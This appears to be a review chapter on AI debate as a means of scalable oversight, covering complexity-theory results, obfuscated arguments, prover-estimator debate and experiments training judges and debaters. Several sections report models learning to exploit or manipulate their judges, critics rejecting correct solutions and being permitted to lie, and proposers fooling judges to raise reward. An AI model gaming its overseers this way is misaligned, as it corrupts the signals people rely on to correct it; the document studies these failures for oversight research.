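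Many small gaps can still add up to a large risk. If each step of oversight succeeds 95% of the time and the steps are independent, all ten steps in a chain succeed only 60% of the time. Engels and colleagues point out that real steps may depend on one another, which could raise or lower that figure. Testing at each stage also requires questions that are hard for the new model and have known answers. Except in areas where a program can check the answers, such questions will run out as models overtake the experts who write them.

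## Finding the one false step: the theory and its limits

A judge that reasons less well than the debaters cannot check everything they say, but if the debaters can narrow their disagreement to a single step, the judge only has to check that step. Theorists have proved that, under ideal conditions, this lets a weak judge settle questions much harder than it could answer alone. The original proof assumes that an honest debater can always find the flaw in a false argument. In 2020, debates between people about physics suggested that honest debaters often can't, and researchers have since designed two new forms of debate to address this problem.

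### What a weak judge can settle in theory

Irving and colleagues took their formal argument from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them. A program that runs in polynomial time plays the judge. This means that as questions get longer, its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of their length, such as the square or the cube, which is a rough definition of a feasible computation. The debaters have unlimited computing power. What the judge can settle then depends on how many turns they take:

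- Without debaters, the judge can only settle questions it can solve alone. Computer scientists call this class of problems P.
- If one debater presents a solution, the judge can settle any question whose solutions it can check, a class called NP. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, is much easier than solving one.
- If a second debater can reply, the judge can also settle whether there is a proposal that survives every possible objection.
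- If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

PSPACE includes problems such as finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns, and counting the prime numbers below an enormous number. A computer might need longer than the age of the universe to solve such a problem directly. The judge can still get the right answer from a debate of manageable length if both debaters play optimally.

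Irving and colleagues describe this result as an analogy, since they don't expect any real model to solve every problem in PSPACE. They use it to argue that a judge's weakness need not limit what developers can train a model to do.

### Ten choices and one line

Counting primes shows how a few turns can replace a lot of checking. Suppose a debater claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. Asked for the count in each half of the range, it answers five from 1 to 8 and two from 9 to 16. A false total cannot be the sum of two true ones, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. The opponent picks the first half, which contains only four primes. The debater splits its claim again, the opponent again picks the false part, and after four choices they disagree only about whether 8 is prime, which the judge can check without counting anything.

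The same method works for a proof. Imagine that a dishonest debater offers a proof of 1,024 lines in which only line 700 is false. That line divides both sides of an equation by a quantity that might be zero. At each turn, the honest debater names the half that contains the error:

| Choices made | Lines still in dispute | Number of lines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 513 to 1,024 | 512 |
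| 2 | 513 to 768 | 256 |
| 3 | 641 to 768 | 128 |
| 6 | 689 to 704 | 16 |
| 8 | 697 to 700 | 4 |
| 10 | 700 | 1 |

After ten choices, the judge reads line 700 and the earlier lines it relies on, sees the illegitimate division, and rejects the proof. A proof of a million lines would take only twenty choices. If the proof is sound and the dishonest debater chooses the halves, every choice leads to a correct line, so the judge accepts the proof.

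When the whole proof is written down, the honest debater can give the line number. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how little the judge then has to read in *Debate is efficient with your time*. They model a computation as a network of simple logical operations. One debater writes down the result of every operation, and the other points to one that is wrong. With 1,024 operations, the judge reads ten binary digits to learn which operation is in dispute, then three more for its claimed result and its two inputs. With a trillion operations, the judge would read about 43 digits.

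Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that the judge cannot do much better. If an answer depends on every digit of a million-digit binary input, the judge has to read at least about 20 digits. They see such small numbers as a reason to hope that debate will use little human time. But their debaters have unlimited computing power, and they list testing the idea with real language models as an open problem. Counting the digits read also leaves out the effort of understanding what the debaters wrote, and thirteen digits are enough only because anyone can check a single logical operation.

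### What the method needs

The ten-choice debate reaches the right verdict only if several conditions hold:

- The honest debater can find the false line.
- The judge can tell whether one line follows from the lines before it.
- Both debaters play nearly optimally, so that the honest one never wastes a turn or gives up a point it could have won.

A small weakness in the debater can greatly reduce the chance of finding the false step, because one wrong choice leaves only correct lines in dispute. Small risks of error add up over ten choices, as they do in a chain of overseers.

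The judge has to rule on only one line of the proof, the one where the debate ends, but better debaters can't make up for its errors there. A judge who is right about single lines 80% of the time will judge 80% of the proofs correctly, however well the debaters argue. Judges can fail even on simple material, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did in the logic debates when it missed flaws that the honest debater had pointed out.

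Most experiments with language models used untrained debaters and three short rounds, so they did not come close to these conditions. No rule made the debaters narrow the dispute, and the judge decided on an overall impression of the transcript, so anything in it could sway the verdict. With only three choices, even a perfect debater would leave 128 of the 1,024 lines in dispute. The small gains in those experiments therefore don't contradict the theorem, but the theorem gives little reason to expect larger ones. It may help explain why rebuttals added almost nothing when researchers tested them, since a reply is most useful when it reduces what the judge has to check.

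A debate that is too short can fail even if nobody lies. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) studied a simple model in which debaters take turns revealing true facts to a judge who draws the correct conclusion from each one. The honest answer wins if each debater has enough turns to reveal every fact that matters, but with fewer turns the judge's error can be large. Suppose the question is whether an odd or even number of seven coins landed heads. Three rounds reveal at most six coins, one per debater per round, and the judge then knows no more about the answer than at the start. In the ten-choice debate, the judge avoids this problem because the debaters also make claims about the parts they don't show, and each can challenge the other's claims.

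### Physics debates between people

The most thorough attempt to make the theory work in ordinary language used people as debaters. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran the tests at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 and described them in *Writeup*. They used questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, including one that asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The debaters understood the physics and the judges didn't, although both could read the whole question. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

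Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with capable judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject. Barnes and colleagues therefore introduced rules much like the halving method. Each side breaks its argument into a few claims, the other side objects, and the next round covers only one disputed claim. Whoever wins the last and narrowest dispute wins the debate.

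The new rules made ambiguity a bigger problem. In one debate, the dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, "its displacement increases, so the water spills over". If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water doesn't spill. If it includes the trapped air, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could switch meanings depending on which half of the argument the honest one attacked, and the honest debater had only 250 characters to explain the trick.

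Barnes and colleagues proposed cross-examination as a remedy. A debater can question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know how the argument continued, so it can't choose the meaning that best suits what came later. Developers can easily copy a language model. For human debaters, the researchers suggested using a teammate who had read only the earlier part.

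### Obfuscated arguments

The next problem was harder to fix. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a false step that neither debater can locate, even though both know the conclusion is wrong. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for building one in formal logic. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim, *F*. It picks some statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

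1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Together these prove *F*, so one of them must be false. If *A* is true, the second is false, and if *A* is false, the first is false. Since nobody knows whether *A* is true, each claim has a 50% chance of being the false one. The debater can then split each claim in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. This gives four claims, each with a 25% chance of being the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and each is 99.9% likely to be true.

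This argument has the same structure as the 1,024-line proof, but the honest debater no longer knows that the error is in line 700. It has to guess at every choice, so its chance of reaching the false line is one in 1,024. The judge can't do much better by checking lines at random. Ten random lines will all be correct 99% of the time, and the judge would have to check 512 lines for an even chance of finding the error.

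An honest debater may need a long argument, so the judge can't distrust arguments just for being long. A dishonest opponent can say that such an argument probably contains a mistake the opponent can't locate, which is what an honest debater says about an obfuscated argument. To tell the two cases apart, the judge has to know how reliable each step is, and tiny differences matter. If each of 1,024 steps is independently 99.9% likely to be right, the whole argument has only a 36% chance of being right. For the whole argument to be 90% reliable, each step must be about 99.99% reliable. Barnes and Christiano mapped out honest physics arguments and found that judges often needed at least 99% confidence in a single claim, which they thought was probably too much to expect of a judge.

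Cryptography has a simple example. RSA-2048 is a very large number that is the product of two primes. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above it, so it has no prime factors at all. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to learn something about the factors to say which. Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that testing for primes is much easier than finding factors. They were more worried about the physics arguments, which looked much like honest ones.

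They believed they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. Their evidence is mainly worked examples. They gave no figures for how often such arguments won, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The examples are therefore better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument is suspicious. The reply was that an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, and is therefore hard to justify to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano distinguish what a model knows through step-by-step reasoning from what it has learned by finding patterns in data, and debate mainly tests the first kind of knowledge.

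Barnes and Christiano concluded that they had been too optimistic about debate. If debaters have realistic computing power, a judge can trust only arguments that the debaters could check themselves. In complexity theory, this reduces what debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly the class of questions with a proof short enough to write out and check.

### Writing the whole argument out

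In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) design a debate that works within that limit. One debater has to write out a complete argument in steps that a person could check, and the other can stop the debate at any step it believes is wrong. The judge then examines only that step. With a feasible amount of computation, the honest side has the advantage even over an opponent with unlimited computing power. The honest side can go through the whole argument step by step, so it doesn't have to search for a hidden flaw.

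One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One debater decides which studies to exclude because of clear flaws. For each study, it estimates the share of people who would agree that the study is flawed, say 75%. If the other debater disputes an estimate, human raters judge that study, and the first debater wins if close to 75% of them agree that it is flawed. The developer needs human judgements about only one study, however many are in the review.

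The guarantee depends on how small errors add up. Suppose a debater misstates the share of people who would agree at every step, but by so little that no single error is worth disputing. Over thousands of steps, this could reverse the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume a limit, *K*, on how sensitive the conclusion is to such errors:

**change in the probability of a "yes" < *K* × largest change in any single judgement**

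If *K* is 2, errors of up to one percentage point in the individual judgements change the final probability by less than two points. The number of human judgements the method needs grows with *K*², but not with the length of the argument.

That number can still be very large, even though it doesn't grow with the length of the argument. With *K* equal to 1, the published protocol requires the judge to detect an error of a sixth of a percentage point in the disputed step. Its formula gives about 20 million judgements, assuming the logarithm is natural. An ordinary opinion poll would need about 350,000 people for that precision. A practical version could presumably accept larger errors in exchange for a weaker guarantee.

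The debaters also have to predict accurately how people would judge each step, and people have to judge the steps correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the method could work if human judgement is wrong on some questions.

A more basic limit is that a complete argument may be too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that a model's own reasoning can be short while the version a person could check is impossibly long. The ten-choice method was attractive because debaters had to spell out only the parts they disputed.

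### Putting a probability on each claim

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep that advantage while preventing a dishonest debater from winning with a flaw that nobody can find. They give the debaters different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator says how likely the answer "yes" is to be correct.
2. The prover breaks the main claim into a few smaller claims that would settle it.
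3. The estimator gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
4. The prover picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

The prover gains points when it correctly says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and loses points when it is wrong. In the last round, the human judgement determines whether the prover was right. In earlier rounds, the estimator's probability for a claim is compared with the probability implied by its estimates for the smaller claims.

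Suppose a dishonest prover offers four claims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 75% chance of being true. The prover picks one and says that 75% is too low. Assume for simplicity that a person judges this claim immediately. The prover gains 0.25 points if the claim is true, which happens three times out of four, and loses 0.75 if it is false, so on average it gains nothing. The estimator only has to give each claim the right probability, whereas an honest debater in the ten-choice method would have to find the flaw.

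The drawback is that the estimator can also cast doubt on a sound argument. An honest prover can overcome this only if it can answer all the smaller claims correctly and its argument is stable, meaning that a little doubt about each claim adds up to only a little doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, *ρ*:

**chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ *ρ* × largest chance that any one claim is wrong**

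A lower *ρ* means a more stable argument. The paper gives the example of a drug that two thirds of studies found effective. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong. If these errors are spread at random among the favourable studies, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong, and the majority is certain to change. This gives a *ρ* of 4, however many studies there are.

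A mathematical proof is far less stable because every line matters. If a proof needs both of its halves, a 1% doubt about each can become a 2% doubt about the whole, so *ρ* is 2 at every split. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels of splitting. For the 1,024-line proof, *d* is 10 and the reward is 1/2,048 of a point. By the same theory, a developer would need around a thousand debates to get a useful training signal, which is about as many as they would need if the opponent picked lines at random.

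The method is therefore better suited to conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence, none of them essential. Even for these conclusions, computation is a practical obstacle. The method's main advantage appears when *ρ* is much smaller than *q*, the number of claims at each split, but the bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is about a billion for ten claims. An estimator that needs less computation may exist, but nobody has shown how to guarantee one.

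Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove only that a suitable estimator exists. Their procedure for constructing it uses the true answers at every step, so developers can't run it on questions they need help with. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar estimator. In an early version of the paper, the definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and are now co-authors.

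The method is designed to fail safely when an argument is unstable. A sound argument may then lose, but a good estimator still prevents a dishonest prover from gaining on average.

### A test with small models

Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train a prover and an estimator in this way in *When Debate Fails*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They used questions about long stories from QuALITY, but let the estimator read the stories. Both players started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, which has about one billion parameters, and larger commercial models judged the final claims. The estimator learned from the verdicts on its probabilities in every training round, and the prover learned by reinforcement learning in every fifth round.

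Neither player clearly improved over up to 100 rounds. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with three and eight billion parameters also failed to learn reliably. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the main one, and the estimator gave almost all of them a probability near 50%.

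These results conflict with several of the theory's assumptions. The estimator's probabilities were poor, the prover didn't break its claims down sensibly, and the judging models' verdicts were noisy. Guan and Hou conclude that a game can reward honesty in theory even if training can't find the honest strategy. They attribute this to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and how language models learn, but say their results do not refute prover–estimator debate.

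The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that small models can fail long before obfuscation becomes the obstacle. The prover behaved almost the same as the original model, so the experiment hardly tested what the rewards would encourage in a model that learned from them. Guan and Hou acknowledge that their models were small and their debates shallow, and that they did not test obfuscated arguments. They recommend making the final verdicts reliable and training the estimator separately before training the two players together.

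### What remains for debate

Proof assistants such as Lean, which verify every line of a formal proof, now do the final check in formal mathematics. People still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they intended, and they can't express most questions about research, policy or software in a form that a program can check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest using Lean for the mathematical claims in an argument and prover–estimator debate for the rest.

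Debate would then handle claims that are often more stable but harder to judge individually. A line of formal proof is either valid or not, whereas reasonable people can disagree about whether a study has a serious flaw. Narrowing the dispute to one study helps only if the judge can competently assess that study.

Debate can sometimes make the judge's task much easier, as in a software example from the same paper. One debater proposes a large change to a program, and the other claims that one function returns the wrong value. They narrow the dispute to a single library call. The first debater cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that it describes a different version from the one in use. The judge can settle this by checking the version number, without understanding the rest of the program. A dispute about whether an experiment measured the right thing may never narrow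 to a question that is so easy to check.

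## Training judges and debaters on problems both can see

The theorems about debate assume that debaters play almost perfectly, but most experiments only prompt ordinary models to argue. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on supervision should focus on what a model can learn, because proving that debate can certify an answer doesn't show how to train a model to find it.

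Only a few experiments have trained judges or debaters without hiding anything from the judge. Fine-tuning weak judges on debates made them about four to seven percentage points more accurate than judges trained on the same questions without debates. That gain is about as large as the four points Arnesen and colleagues got by training debaters when the text was hidden from the judge. Training the debaters kept a weak judge reliable for longer than training a single model did, but critics also learned to exploit their judges. These results are more encouraging than the failed attempt to train a small prover and estimator.

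### Teaching a judge to use debates

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues suspected that judges were good at answering questions but had little practice weighing arguments. Charlie George tested this the same year in *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*. He used questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible wrong option. One copy of GPT-4o then defended that option and another defended the correct one over three turns.

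George fine-tuned each judge on 500 debates labelled with the correct answers. George also trained a second copy of the same model, the "blind" judge, on the same 500 questions and answers without the debates. The blind judge is a stricter baseline than ordinary direct answering because both judges had the same chance to learn the subject matter and the question format. The test used 1,000 other questions, each judged twice, with the order of the debaters reversed the second time.

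| Judge | Blind | Debates between copies of GPT-4o | The same, with each argument the best of four drafts | Debates between copies of the judge's own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.2% | 73.15% | 75.2% | 69.75% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.0% | 79.25% | 79.75% | 77.65% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | – | – | 82.85% (not significant) |

With the best drafts, both weak judges gained between six and seven points. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 never scored above the blind judge, whichever model supplied the debates. This is the best evidence so far that lack of practice is part of why debate usually helps so little.

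Measured against GPT-4o's blind score as a rough ceiling, ordinary debates recovered 37% of the performance gap for GPT-3.5 and 92% for GPT-4o mini. The 92% is probably too high, since GPT-4o itself scored higher when it could read a debate.

The last column leaves it unclear where the benefit comes from. GPT-4o mini gained 4.65 points from debates between copies of itself and only 1.6 more when GPT-4o debated, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of its gain therefore didn't require a more capable debater. The blind judge learned just to give an answer, but a debate contains written reasoning about both options, so GPT-4o mini may have benefited from reading reasoning it could have produced itself. A comparison with a blind judge that reasons step by step before answering would test this. The explanation doesn't work for GPT-3.5, which gained almost nothing from its own debates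 but about four points from GPT-4o's.

The result also depended on which debates the judges were trained on. When George trained judges on debates by models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, debate no longer helped. George suggests that the judges learned to ignore the arguments, which would make sense if many of the weaker debaters' arguments were uninformative. On GPQA, debate had not helped with prompting alone, and there were too few questions for fine-tuning.

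### Familiar debates and better debates

George's fine-tuned GPT-3.5 judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher Elo ratings. A reader objected that this judge had trained only on debates by GPT-4o, so it might do worse on debates by GPT-4o mini or GPT-3.5 simply because they were less familiar, even if the arguments were equally good.

George replied that an untrained judge gives the debaters roughly the same Elo ratings, and that training a separate judge on each debater's arguments would produce a similar trend. The first point shows that the ratings don't depend on what the judge trained on, but the objection was mainly about accuracy. The second point would answer the objection if it's right, and the table above partly tests it. For the last column, George apparently trained each judge on debates by its own model, so the GPT-3.5 judge was already familiar with GPT-3.5's arguments.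 It still scored 3.4 points lower on GPT-3.5's debates than the GPT-4o judge did on GPT-4o's. Unfamiliarity can't explain that difference, though it may have exaggerated the trend.

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence, though its judges compare solutions instead of reading debates. Three models were trained to pick the correct one of two solutions written by the same model, using MMLU-Pro and olympiad-style mathematics. The models that wrote the solutions were split into a weaker, mostly older group, which solved 17–26% of the mathematics problems, and a stronger group, which solved 42–50%. On the weaker group's solutions, judges trained on the stronger group's solutions did about as well as judges trained on the weaker group's. The objection concerns this direction, from stronger to weaker, and here unfamiliarity did little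 harm.

Accuracy suffered more when judges trained on weaker models' solutions and assessed stronger models' solutions than when they did the reverse. On the mathematics problems, every judge trained on weaker models' solutions became less accurate at assessing stronger models' solutions, with all three training methods. Retraining on the stronger models' solutions helped. The judges also did worse on new questions than on new solutions to questions they had trained on.

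A developer would face both problems, because each new model is stronger than the last and supervision is most useful on questions without known answers. Keeping the judge up to date requires new labelled examples. Using grade-school mathematics, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes one way to update the judge along with the models it supervises. A model writes some solutions to help the judge and others to fool it, and the judge learns from equal numbers of each. But this training relies on a program to check which solutions are right. For questions whose answers nobody can check, a developer would have to train the judge on easier ones and hope that its skill carries over.

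### Training debaters against a fixed judge

In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues did the reverse, training the debaters and leaving the judge unchanged. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult competition for school students. Half were for training and half for testing, and the experimenters compared four ways of rewarding the model:

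- **One turn.** The proposer writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is right.
- **Two turns.** A critic reads the solution and responds in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge then decides.
- **Three turns.** The proposer also replies to the critic before the judge decides.
- **True answers.** A program compares the final answer with the answer key. This shows roughly how well the model could do if the judge never made a mistake.

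A single model plays both proposer and critic and learns from both roles. The judge gives eight separate verdicts on each exchange. If six favour the proposer, the proposer scores 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so one score can rise only if the other falls. Each role can reason privately at length, but the judge and the opponent see only its final text.

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved about 67% of the test problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level, soon overtook the judge, and peaked at about 75% with debate. The experiment therefore tests a model that moves somewhat ahead of its judge during training, not one that starts far ahead.

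| Training reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, one turn | 72.6% |
| Judge, two turns | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between one-turn training and training on true answers, a gain of only two percentage points. The gain is probably real, but the published 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak is too high because it assumes that repeated attempts at the same problem are independent. The 45% figure is less certain because only one run used true answers. It would have been 37% if that run had peaked one percentage point higher, or 57% if it had peaked one point lower.

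More importantly, accuracy declined after its peak with one-turn training, as described earlier, but levelled off and stayed high with debate. This makes debate much safer to use, because a developer using one-turn training would have to stop at the right moment without an answer key.

### The judge's accuracy during training

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely its verdicts follow the truth. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance:

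**MCC = (right accepted × wrong rejected − wrong accepted × right rejected) / √(all accepted × all rejected × all right × all wrong)**

The following invented figures show why they needed such a measure. The proposer submits 100 solutions, 70 of them right, both before and after it learns to exploit the judge:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 63 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 9 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
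| Proposer's average reward | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Judge's accuracy | 84% | 75% |
| MCC | 0.61 | 0.33 |

The proposer's reward rises by 21 points although its solutions are no better. The judge's accuracy drops only moderately, because most solutions are right and the judge now accepts nearly all of them. The MCC almost halves, which better reflects how weakly the verdicts now correlate with whether a solution is right.

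In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily with one turn and stayed stable for much longer with two. The score could stay stable even if both players kept finding new ways to influence the judge, as long as their gains cancelled out. To check for this, the researchers matched proposers and critics from slightly different stages of training. Later critics stopped doing consistently better after roughly the first quarter of training, and later proposers after about 40%, which is also when accuracy levelled off. Neither player seemed to be getting stronger after that.

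Debate training took longer to reach its peak because the researchers used a learning rate a quarter as high to keep two-player training stable, and because only half of each batch taught the model to solve problems.

### A weaker judge and a third turn

To widen the capability gap, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. This took away much of the judge's ability to work through a problem but did not change what it knew.

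With the weakened judge, each added turn, up to three, improved both the judge's MCC and the accuracy of the solutions. Three turns with this judge produced almost the same solution accuracy as two turns with the normal judge, so the extra turn made up for much of the lost reasoning. With the normal judge, a third turn showed no advantage in preliminary runs.

This is one of the few results in which a rebuttal clearly helped a judge that could see everything. In the tests by Elasky and colleagues, speeches after the first critique added almost nothing, but those debaters had not trained against the judge. A rebuttal may become useful once a critic has learned to mislead the judge, because the proposer can then correct the critic's false objections.

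The third turn didn't make the weakened judge as reliable as the normal one. Its MCC started lower and then declined about as fast as the normal judge's did with two turns. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the level, since a model can still learn which way to improve from a poor but steady judge. They also found that both players still tried to manipulate this judge, even though the solutions improved.

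### Critics who know the truth but cannot convey it

The critic's reward stopped rising early in training, so Kenton and colleagues tested whether the critic had reached the limit of its ability. They kept the proposer fixed and trained only the critic, this time using the answer key. The critic learned reasonably well to tell whether a solution was right when they rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict.

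The two rewards are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that the critic could often recognise an error but not convince the judge of it. The researchers think the judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear signal, or may have changed its verdict too rarely. In either case, a more knowledgeable critic wouldn't help much unless the judge also improved.

They scored solutions by their final answers, which made the judge's job harder. A critic could find a real error in a solution whose final answer was right, as in the mathematics debates of Elasky and colleagues. The judge might then have to solve the whole problem again, whereas the theory lets a dispute end at a single step the judge can check.

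In ordinary debate training, the critic gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, whether or not the solution is correct. In some runs, the researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode this instruction and the critic ended up attacking almost everything. The researchers accept this because they would discard the critic after training. Kenton and colleagues explain that only the proposer's first answer would reach users, so a critic may even lie if that makes the proposer more accurate.

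Rewards also overrode instructions to give wrong answers. A proposer told to answer incorrectly started with very low accuracy, but during training it peaked at about the same accuracy as a normally instructed proposer. With the weakened judge, debate reached roughly its usual peak even when both players were told to mislead, although the judge became less reliable. An instruction is easy to unlearn, so these results are weak evidence about a model whose training has made it deceptive.

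Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment got almost all of debate's benefit from an untrained critic, but in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debate with a fixed critic did no better than one-turn training and sometimes did worse. The methods may explain the difference. Arcadia Alignment selected among solutions that the proposer had already written, one problem at a time, so the proposer could not learn tactics that work across problems. In long training, the proposer may learn to exploit a fixed critic as well as the judge.

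### Better solutions from a less accurate judge

Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau (2026) ran a similar experiment on competition mathematics at about the same time. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as both proposer and critic, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, and compared two-turn and four-turn debates with training the proposer alone.

Solution accuracy rose in every run. With the weak judge, both kinds of debate did better than training the proposer alone but worse than training on true answers. When Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B itself as the judge, the methods gave similar results, probably because this judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly.

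The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In the four-turn debates, the weak judge's accuracy fell sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The stronger judge got worse in the same way, but more slowly and less severely. The accuracy of the proposer's solutions kept rising despite these errors.

This is possible because training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones (invented figures). Its verdicts are nearly useless for telling whether a particular solution is right, but a right solution still receives four times as much reward on average as a wrong one. The proposer can keep learning as long as that difference remains. If the critic persuaded the judge to reject everything, there would be no difference to learn from.

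The kind of error the judge makes also matters. A proposer training alone benefits when the judge accepts wrong solutions, while a critic benefits when the judge rejects right ones. Elasky and colleagues consider accepting wrong solutions the worse mistake in training, but a judge that rejects many right solutions would be a poor guide for someone checking answers after training.

The improvement in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of these problems, and that Wells and colleagues made room for improvement by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to work within that limit. Wells and colleagues also report results from only one random seed per method, and they had put more effort into improving the prompts for debate than those for the proposer alone. They call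 the results signs of life and caution against reading much into them.

### How long the judge lasts

On this evidence, debate training delays the judge's failure but doesn't prevent it. In the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge remained informative for some time after the proposer had stopped improving. A delay that long might be enough for a developer who trains a model for a limited time and then replaces the judge.

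But the delay depended on restricting the critic. Kenton and colleagues report that in early runs without word limits, the critic won almost every debate and accuracy collapsed. They now expect debate training to lead to exploitation by default unless the players are restricted in some way. A word limit is crude because it can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. The longest responses they tested had 150 words, which may be enough for a competition problem but not for a flaw in a large program or a research plan.

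A critic that exploits the judge is easier to notice than a proposer that does. If the critic wins nearly every debate, the developer can tell that something is wrong without an answer key, unless the proposer really is getting almost every problem wrong. A proposer that fools the judge is harder to notice because its reward rises, as it would if its solutions were improving.

Another result from Kenton and colleagues suggests why a fixed judge is so vulnerable. Models trained on true answers received much higher rewards on the training problems than on new ones, while models trained on the judge's verdicts did almost as well on new problems as on the training problems. The contrast was larger when the models had only a fifth of the training data. The researchers infer that learning to influence the judge generalises more easily than learning mathematics, because the judge's weaknesses are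 much the same on every problem, while each problem may need a different mathematical idea. If so, even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach the model habits that it applies to the others.

Retraining the judge during debate training is an obvious next step, and George suggested it in 2024. None of the experiments above trained debaters by reinforcement learning against a judge that also learns from the debates, on difficult problems that both the judge and the debaters can see. Carro and colleagues still describe preventing debaters from exploiting the judge as an open challenge.

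A more demanding test would continue training well after accuracy levels off, with judges of several strengths, and record when each judge stops distinguishing right solutions from wrong ones. Some runs could retrain the judge along the way, using only labels from easier problems, as a real developer might have to. For tasks without an answer key, Kenton and colleagues propose training a small model with a small judge and checking the results with a much more capable judge not used in training. This would show whether debate also protects a judge on questions of quality or taste, where a critic can always find something to object to.
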